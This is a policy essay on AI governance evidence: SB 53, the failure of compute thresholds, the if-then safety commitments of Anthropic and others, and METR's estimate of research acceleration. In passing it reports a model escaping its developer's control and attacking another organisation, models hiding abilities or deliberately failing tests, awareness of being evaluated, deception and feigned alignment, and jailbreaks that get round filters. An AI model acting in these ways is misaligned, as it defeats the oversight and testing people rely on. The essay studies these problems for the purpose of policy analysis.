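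The most detailed study of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify*, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call the law a critical first step and consider producing evidence its main purpose. They note that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since become documented concerns. But they conclude that California must still build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. The state also has to settle basic questions, including how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive.

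Several of the study's writers had helped design the approach they were assessing. Scott Singer, the lead writer, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had both worked on the 2025 expert report, and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. Their general praise for the law therefore deserves some caution. Their admission that the law may miss serious incidents is more persuasive, because they are criticizing an approach they helped design.

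SB 53 had produced little public evidence about incidents by December 2026. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027, so the state may know more than it has disclosed. But the best-known AI safety incident of the law's first year fell outside its reporting rules, and the state needed a subpoena to learn more about it. That incident was the most public test of the claim about SB 53's effects, and so far the result counts against the claim.

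Evidence from elsewhere did change policy. In September, Newsom revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting proposals include mandatory safety standards, independent oversight and authority to shut models down (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Wiener responded, "Welcome to the team", though Newsom still calls the veto "the right decision at the time".

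Newsom's position is at least consistent, since the evidence was much stronger in 2026 than in 2024. The hack showed that a model could escape its developer's control and attack another organisation. It did not show that a model could cause mass casualties, which the members of Congress had disputed. Supporters of the new proposals can therefore cite real events for part of the capability claim, but the gravest harms that SB 1047 addressed have still only been described. Newsom's defence also leaves out that the veto deprived the state of audits and incident reports that might have supplied evidence sooner.

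California also gives a rough idea of how quickly a prepared government can act. In December Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to lower the law's threshold for a catastrophe from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and to let a state agency shut models down in an emergency. Newsom, in his final weeks in office, planned an order to let agencies start the administrative work before the legislature had passed any such bill (Wolffe 2026, *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of the legislature votes to bring them in sooner. A bill passed in 2027 would therefore normally take effect about eighteen months after the hack. If METR's recent doubling time held, the time horizon of the best models would grow roughly thirtyfold in that period.

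## Compute thresholds: a premise overtaken by events

California's SB 53 covers only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). A compute threshold like this lets everyone know which models a law covers before anyone tests them. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year fell below the threshold.

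### The proposal and the conjecture beneath it

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer of a general-purpose model above it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any "systemic risks" and report serious incidents, unless it can persuade the Commission that the model poses no such risks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10^26, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers of models above these thresholds had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York both adopted its 10^26 threshold.

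For a standard language model, engineers estimate the total as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and the tokens are the word fragments in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of text needs about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under California's line.

A compute threshold rests on the conjecture that nearly every model with dangerous abilities will have taken more than the stated number of operations to train. In 2023, researchers had good evidence for a weaker claim, that language models improve smoothly and regularly at predicting text as developers add parameters, data and compute. But a legislature that writes a number into law also assumes that the same number will still separate the dangerous models from the rest several years later.

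*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) made the most careful case for the approach. It argued that training compute correlates with capability and risk, and that developers can count it and know it early, since they plan large training runs in advance. Outsiders can also verify it, because a large run occupies thousands of chips in a data centre. No other measure available in 2024 had all these advantages. Heim and Koessler recommended compute only as an initial filter, to decide which models regulators should examine more closely. Tests and risk assessments would then determine what safeguards a model needed.

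### Early criticism and the filter defence

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, criticized the conjecture in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker called hard-coded thresholds shortsighted and wrote that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", a passage quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). One of Hooker's examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, outperformed within a year. By the formula above, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and the Llama model about 7 × 10^23, roughly a fifth as many. A threshold between the two would therefore have applied only to Falcon, the weaker model.

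Developers can also improve a model with little extra training. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains, they can let it reason for longer before it answers, train it on the outputs of a larger model, or fine-tune it, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold laws and finds that none imposes duties based on the compute a model uses after training. It still describes thresholds as a useful way to pick out models that may be highly capable.

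Heim and Koessler had already conceded much of this, calling compute an imperfect proxy for risk and wanting regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for what developers must count, to make the proxy harder to cheat. Casper and colleagues' proposal to register frontier models also needs some simple test of which models to include.

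Calling a threshold a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that it catches harmless models, because later tests can clear them. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, since nobody has to test those. Suppose k is the share of dangerous models that are above the threshold, and t is the share of those that testers recognise as dangerous. The law then catches k × t of the dangerous models. If k is 0.9 and t is 0.4, that is 36%. If k drops to 0.3, it is 12%, and even perfect tests would raise it only to 30%. So for a first filter, evidence about whether highly capable models fall below the threshold matters most.

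### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. Many took considerably less. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

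Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives his forecast that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single run, even without limiting the pace of its research.

Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that exceeded 10^26. If either did, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53 and has to publish a safety framework. But the law requires transparency reports only for new frontier models, so Anthropic could release a model below the threshold without one, however capable it was.

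The disclosure also weakens the argument that compute is hard to hide. Kaplan says public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. Vladimir_Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models initially took 3 × 10^26 operations, and now thinks they took about half as much computing hardware as that guess implied. Someone who knows how many chips a company used still has to guess how busy they were and which number format they used, and chips perform many more operations per second in less precise formats. A regulator with legal access to the company's records could avoid these problems, so compute is easier to verify than most properties of a model only for people with that access.

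### How fast a fixed number goes out of date

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a single scale of capability and estimated how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same point on it. Their estimate was about sixfold a year. If the gain is g per year, a capability that once took T operations takes T / g^n after n years. With T at 10^26, g at 6 and n at 3, the result is

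10^26 / 6^3 = 10^26 / 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23.

A model far below the threshold today could thus match one that would have been at the threshold when Biden signed the order. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, reports other estimates of the gain, ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table shows the result for each estimate.

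| Gain per year | Operations needed after three years | Time for the need to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The calculation makes the simplifying assumptions that the rate of improvement is constant and that every developer has the best methods, although companies keep many of theirs secret. It also measures general capability, which may not track the ability to help with a weapon.

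The most serious simplification is to use the same gain at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new model design is 4 times as efficient as the old one in a run of 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20. A small developer would gain little from such a design. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case. The usual model is C = A × T, where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. In the extreme case, better algorithms help only a developer with enough compute to exploit them, which gives

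C = T × min(A, T).

Reaching capability C then takes at least √C units of compute, however good the algorithms become. If the truth is somewhere between the two models, a threshold goes out of date more slowly than the table shows, and it may never need to fall below a certain level. The calculation is therefore a reason to expect a fixed threshold to fail, but a poor guide to where to set a new one.

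### What the evidence refuted

Most of the models that Anthropic, a leading developer, released in 2026 were below the 10^26 compute threshold, so that threshold does not ensure that a law covers frontier models. It is unclear whether a threshold of 10^25 would also miss them, because Anthropic has not said how far below 10^26 they were.

Training compute failed only in part as a proxy for capability. At Anthropic, larger models are still more capable than smaller ones of the same generation. 凤凰网 reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 went through the later stages of training together, starting from progressively larger and stronger base models. But the evidence refutes the idea that one number can rank models from different years. If a model's date and the quality of its developer's methods are unknown, its training compute is a much weaker guide to its abilities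 than the drafters of the thresholds hoped.

Test results from the same four models complicate the link between compute and danger. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, the smallest model scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan considers this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware that it might be in a test. A larger model may have more dangerous abilities but be less inclined to misuse them, and operation counts don't measure either directly.

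A bad way of identifying highly capable models does not weaken the case for making their developers test them and report incidents, because that case rests on what the models can do. California's legislators anticipated part of the problem. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) state that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation. The legislators did not foresee that models at the frontier would fall below the compute threshold.

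backslashN argues that the damage is greater for international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. National regulators can find a large company by other means, but inspectors looking for a secret project may have little evidence of it except its hardware. Vladimir_Nesov replies that the most dangerous abilities may still require more compute than most Claude models did, so such agreements may have lost time without becoming useless.

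### Repairs and rescues

Anyone can save a failed theory by changing it, so Popper accepted such changes only if they made the theory easier to test. The same standard is useful for laws. A change to a failed threshold is a repair if it explains why the old one failed and makes a new claim that could also turn out false. A rescue, which only removes the conflict with the evidence, may still be good policy for a year or two, because a law can be useful even if its premise may not last, but its advocates should not present it as a solution.

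Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. At a sixfold gain per year, a tenfold cut makes up for about 15 months of progress. By itself, the cut is a rescue, since the same reasoning will soon justify another. A threshold that fell every year on a published schedule would be closer to a repair, because the schedule would be based on a prediction of how fast the frontier moves, and that prediction could be wrong.

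Lower thresholds also cover more companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* that 10^25 is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations that leading models take and would burden smaller developers. Kaplan's disclosure four days later undermines the comparison, at least for Anthropic, because most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations. The worry about smaller developers is still reasonable, because a well-funded start-up can afford to reach 10^25. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million.

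Repeatedly lowering the threshold would eventually become pointless. A gaming chip that sustains 6 × 10^13 operations a second performs about 2 × 10^21 in a year. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, one that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be trained on that chip within a year in about six years' time, though probably later if the gains are smaller at small scales. *The Closing Window* concludes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

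A California State Assembly committee presented SB 1047's $100 million spending threshold as a reassurance, because only a new law could change the amount. But if a better algorithm cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a sixth, it cuts the cost to a sixth too, and cheaper chips cut it further. A fixed spending threshold therefore goes out of date even faster than a fixed compute threshold, and while it protects start-ups, it doesn't help identify capable models.

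**Company-level triggers.** A law could instead cover every model from a company whose total research effort exceeds some amount. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed such triggers in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), more than a year before Kaplan's disclosure, so the idea was not devised in response to it. The idea also fits Kaplan's account of what went wrong. Kaplan says the size of one training run is no longer a good guide, but compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

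There is some theoretical support for this. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With labour unchanged, doubling a company's research compute speeds up its progress by about 37%. This figure comes from an equation whose exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the main result does not depend on the exact equation. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules on research compute.

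A company-level trigger is a real repair because it rests on a new claim, that companies below the line will not produce frontier models. A small company could refute that claim, for instance by training a strong model on the outputs of another company's model. SB 53 already has a company-level test, but it can only reduce the number of developers covered, because the law's main duties apply only to companies that meet both the compute threshold and a revenue requirement. Legislators added the revenue requirement to spare start-ups, and later raised it from $100 million to $500 million, as California State Assembly analyses record. The mandatory standards that the Governor of California proposed in November would instead apply to all AI companies. That would solve the problem of missed models, but advocates would have to show that the standards are light enough for companies whose models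 pose little danger.

A law could also apply when a model shows a dangerous ability, as developers' own safety policies already do. Capability tests measure what legislators care about instead of a proxy for it, and a later incident can show that a test missed something. But nobody can test a model before it exists, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts. Regulators would also still need an easy way to decide which models to test thoroughly.

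OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss, which is available earlier, as a basis for limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor their models better. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who doubts that it is exactly the right measure but thinks it much better than compute alone. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, but not what a model learns after pretraining. In figures reported by 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and its o3 model 0.902, where lower is better. But o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, so a limit on loss could stop the weaker model and allow the stronger one. Kaplan adds that developers could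 make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, whereas to look worse on a capability index they would have to spoil the product or cheat. Kaplan therefore recommends using loss as an early warning, together with capability tests of the finished model and measures of how much AI is speeding up research. This combination solves the problem only if its advocates say in advance which measure takes precedence when the measures conflict.

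**Powers to update.** The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust a key definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the state's technology department reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes, which only the legislature can make. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend the 10^25 threshold itself and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk.

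Such powers are probably the most useful of these changes, and also the easiest to use to rescue a proposal from contrary evidence. Whatever happens to the frontier, an advocate can reply that the agency will adjust the number. No evidence could count against that reply unless the law specifies when the agency has to act. A legislature could require a new threshold within 90 days whenever a model below the existing threshold scores nearly as well as the best model on an agreed set of tests. Critics could then look for such models and check whether the agency met its deadline. California's technology department could recommend a rule like this in its first review, due by 1 January 2027. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page already invites comments on what should count as a frontier model.

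## Company safeguards triggered by dangers that could not be ruled out

Several AI developers have promised stricter safeguards for any model that has a specified dangerous capability, regardless of how much computation went into it. These if-then commitments are the company counterpart of the if-then protocols that Bommasani's group recommended to governments. In 2025 and 2026, developers had to apply their commitments without knowing whether their models had those capabilities.

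### Agreeing on the response first

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and argued for it in detail in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies.

In Karnofsky's main example, a model crosses a "tripwire" if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Once a model crosses the tripwire, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably keeps determined users from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.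 In practice, it would probably have to pause development as its models approached the tripwire.

Someone who expects the ability within a year and someone who thinks it will never arrive can both accept this. The first expects important safeguards soon, and the second expects to pay for little more than testing. But the compromise lasts only if they can later agree whether a model has crossed the tripwire.

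Testers cannot directly measure whether a model could help novices build a weapon, since that would mean asking them to build a real one. They instead use substitutes such as laboratory exercises with harmless materials and, most commonly, simple question-and-answer tests. A model that does badly on the questions would almost certainly be a poor adviser, but one that does well might be too, because the real project is much harder than the test. A high score on an easy test therefore doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, with safeguards applied once tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire, and concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule the ability out completely.

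The early company policies differed mostly in how firmly they tied a response to each ability. OpenAI rated risks from low to critical. It would not release a model still rated "high" after safeguards, and it would stop developing one still rated "critical". Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and promised to pause if it could not meet the level a model required. Google DeepMind listed critical abilities but decided on the safeguards case by case. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, frameworks like these became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

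### The biological safeguards of 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its level 3 safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had begun preparing them earlier because it expected one of its next models to need them. The company's policy required the safeguards for any model that had reached the threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. At the same time, it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the ordinary level 2 safeguards.

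One of the tests was a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon and graders scored the plans. In the results Anthropic published with the models, people using only the internet averaged 25%, people who also had Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. The average with Opus 4 was about 2.5 times the internet-only average, and the average with Sonnet 4 was about 1.7 times.

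These differences are substantial, but the trial scored written plans and did not measure how much a model would help with materials or laboratory work. The scores therefore suggested that Opus 4 was more useful to a would-be attacker than Sonnet 4, but they did not show that either model could enable a novice to build a working weapon.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for "high" capability, but it applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

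Both companies acted on a harm that was, in Betz's terms, merely articulated. Their decisions were sensible, but they can't count as successful predictions. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have prevented one, or the models may never have been able to help with one.

### The burden of proof and the price of precaution

Anthropic's policy required the company to show that Opus 4 was safe before releasing it with the ordinary safeguards. If the policy had required proof of danger before Anthropic added stronger ones, the company would have released the model with the ordinary safeguards. But Anthropic also wrote the rule, ran most of the tests and decided what they showed, so the requirement protects the public less than it would if someone else judged the results.

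The safeguards combine security against theft of the model's weights by sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government with filters that block dangerous answers as the model produces them. Anthropic also runs slower, more powerful filters that look for successful "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's restrictions. Some users are exempt from the blocking.

Filters impose a fairly small burden. *Constitutional Classifiers*, an early 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, reported that an experimental version increased refusals of users' ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. These figures leave out the cost of security, and the average increase in refusals hides differences between users. A biologist with a legitimate question is far more likely to be refused than someone asking for a recipe.

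A low price makes it easier to justify acting on a danger that nobody has ruled out. Suppose that a safeguard would prevent a loss of 100 if the model is dangerous and costs c whether it is or not. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, the safeguard has a positive expected value when

100p > c.

If either safeguard would prevent a loss of 100, filters that cost 1 are worth installing when the chance that the danger is real exceeds 1%, while a long pause that costs 30 is worth it only above 30%. A company that puts the chance at 10% should therefore install the filters and keep working. Being unable to rule out a danger is a much better reason to install filters than to pause, yet advocates of if-then commitments often attach both responses to the same tripwire.

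The rule also becomes harder to escape as models improve. A developer can clear a model only if the model does badly on a test that a dangerous one would pass. Once every new model does well on the easy tests, the company has to invent harder tests or apply the safeguards to every new model. That may be fine if the safeguards are cheap filters, but people who expected to pay only for tests will feel that the terms of the compromise have changed.

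### A threshold met by expectation

The other important commitment concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If AI makes research faster and the results make the next AI better still, a company might lose the ability to understand or control its own work. Anthropic's policy therefore includes a threshold for research, which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains in detail. Anthropic can meet it in either of two ways:

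1. A model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
2. The company observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the best sustained period before such help. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

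Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra notes that progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms might have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a model much like Tadepalli's, but gives labour and computing power equal weight. If computing power stays the same, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive.

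On 2 November 2026, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published its assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not believe met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

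There is a good argument for letting an expectation of faster progress trigger safeguards. Benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time they show faster progress, the research behind it is months old. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. A company that waited to observe faster progress could therefore adopt its safeguards after the period they were meant to cover.

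Outsiders can't check an expectation without seeing the forecast behind it. In its filing, Anthropic does not say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw forecasts for future models, but they were among the material Anthropic kept out of METR's published assessment.

### METR's estimate and the redactions

METR spent eleven weeks on that assessment, from August to October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's blog summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

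They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Their main published evidence is Anthropic's version of a general capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the threshold of 2 is well inside it. When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the estimate dropped to 1.4. Either the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or the company had tuned its models to benchmarks less than its competitors had.

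METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The cause matters because the threshold excludes a doubling that comes mainly from more staff or more chips. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so readers cannot evaluate the guess. The published trend also relies on models the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

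METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so critics at least know what is missing. Anthropic's worry about speeding up its competitors is also plausible, and anyone who fears a race should share it. Still, hardly anyone is in a position to criticise METR's conclusion, so it has faced little outside criticism, and readers have to rely on METR's competence and independence.

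METR's work exposed a gap in what Anthropic had told the public. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that the acceleration was below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less confident. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

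METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the published version in November and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. The parties disagree only slightly about the pace, but a factor of 2.03 triggers the commitment and a factor of 1.97 does not, even though the two situations are almost identical.

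### A commitment its author can change

When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, the consequences were lighter than people would have expected from its early policies. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company's original policy said that the safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic has since revised the policy repeatedly.

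Anthropic made two of the revisions shortly before releasing Opus 4. In March 2025, it split its research threshold into one for a model that could fully automate entry-level research and another for a model that could dramatically speed up progress. In May, days before the release, it widened the group of insiders whom its level 3 security did not have to stop. That month, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, criticised the company for weakening its promises.

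Version 3.0, from February 2026, changed much more. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. In return, it promised a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review of some of them. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Four more versions followed, on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July. The last of them, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was in force when the company said it had met the research threshold.

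Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, defended version 3.0 in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but correctly pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar promises. The 2024 article had recommended such an escape clause. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely nevertheless believe it broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

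The competitive argument has some merit. If one careful developer stops and the others continue, the public may lose that developer's influence and gain little safety. But Anthropic knew about competition in 2023. A promise to pause is useful to outsiders mainly because it holds even when pausing would hurt the company. A company that withdraws the promise when that happens has given them little to rely on. The 2024 article had also warned that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

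The remaining response is mostly monitoring and research. Anthropic plans to record critical development activity, use AI to search the records for security threats and misconduct by people or models, and test its models systematically for misalignment. It met a related goal in October. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for attacking its biological filters. The company compared this system with the combined efforts of outsiders whom it pays to find jailbreaks through its bug-bounty programmes. The commitment is useful because it had a date and could have failed, though Anthropic judged the result itself. On the research threshold, the company said in November only that it was evaluating the implications and would publish further reports.

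A trigger can also weaken without formal revision, because people get used to things that once alarmed them. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what commitments someone would have written in 2020, and suggests one to pause if AI showed deceptive behaviour or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done these things or come close, and no company paused. Some of the change is legitimate learning, since deception in laboratory tests has turned out to be less immediately disastrous than many people might have guessed. But a company can describe any retreat as learning, so outsiders need to see what it learned.

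### When tests no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones

Even a company that never touched its thresholds would have trouble applying them. An invented example shows why. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, that a dangerous model always passes a certain easy test, and that 60% of harmless models pass it too. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is dangerous after it passes is

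0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 16%,

and after it fails the chance is zero. The table shows what happens if the test becomes too easy, so that every harmless model passes, or if dangerous models recognise the test and deliberately fail it 30% of the time.

| Situation | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| The test works as intended | 16% | 0% |
| Every model passes | 10% | No model fails |
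| Dangerous models fail on purpose 30% of the time | 11% | 8% |

When every model passes, the test provides no information, and the tester is left with the 10% they started with. The problem is worse in one respect if dangerous models sometimes hide their ability, because failing the test then no longer clears a model. The if-then commitments of 2025 depended on clearing models that failed.

Anthropic's tests of research ability came close to saturation, and the company turned to other evidence, including a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and earlier work had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*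 adds that the report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence.

Controlled experiments on the benefits of AI get harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it. METR has measured AI's effect on programmers by deciding for each task whether they may use it. In a February update, METR (2026) quoted a developer who avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, for fear of having to do them without AI. A study that leaves out the tasks where AI helps most tends to understate the benefit.

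AI models are now often aware that they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation examines how a model chooses to behave, not what it is able to do, so the figure does not show that the model hid any ability, or that it would have behaved worse if it had suspected nothing. A model that suspected a test just as often in ordinary use might behave the same way there. But good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested, and nobody knows how much weaker.

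The institute's earlier overview, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, describes three kinds of oversight: testing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Monitoring and investigations can supply evidence of how a model behaves when it is not being tested. But they come later, which is a serious drawback when the danger is a biological attack and less of one when it is a gradual change in how a company does its research.

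### Does the commitment still work?

An if-then commitment can work without a measurement of the danger if its condition is something people can observe. The biological rule of 2025 did this fairly well. Nobody knew whether Opus 4 would help a novice obtain a weapon, but Anthropic could tell that its tests had not ruled this out. A developer could go further and promise to apply the safeguards whenever its tests become too easy or its models recognise them too often. The loss of a reliable test would then trigger the safeguards instead of giving the company a reason to delay them.

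Requiring safeguards when a danger can't be ruled out works for filters and security, which a company can apply without losing much if the model turns out to be harmless. It is much less convincing for a pause, because a company would have to stop, perhaps for years, whenever its testers fell behind, while competitors who tested less carried on. People who want a pause therefore need better evidence of danger or a rule that binds the competitors too.

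The research threshold is harder to rewrite in this way. To apply it, someone must estimate how fast Anthropic would have improved its models without AI, which nobody can observe, and then separate the effect of automation from the effects of staff and chips. Better access helps only up to a point, since neither METR's staff nor Anthropic's own researchers could say with confidence whether the company had crossed the threshold in July.

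## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: two forecasts and the policies they support

Anthropic set a threshold for automated research because it might quickly produce AI that nobody understands or controls. Automated research might instead produce better software that the rest of the economy takes decades to absorb. Two works published in April 2025 argue for these opposing forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI could overtake people at every task by the end of 2027. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will matter as much as electricity did and spread about as slowly.

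### From automated coding to loss of control

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with four others, including Scott Alexander. It follows OpenBrain, an invented American company.
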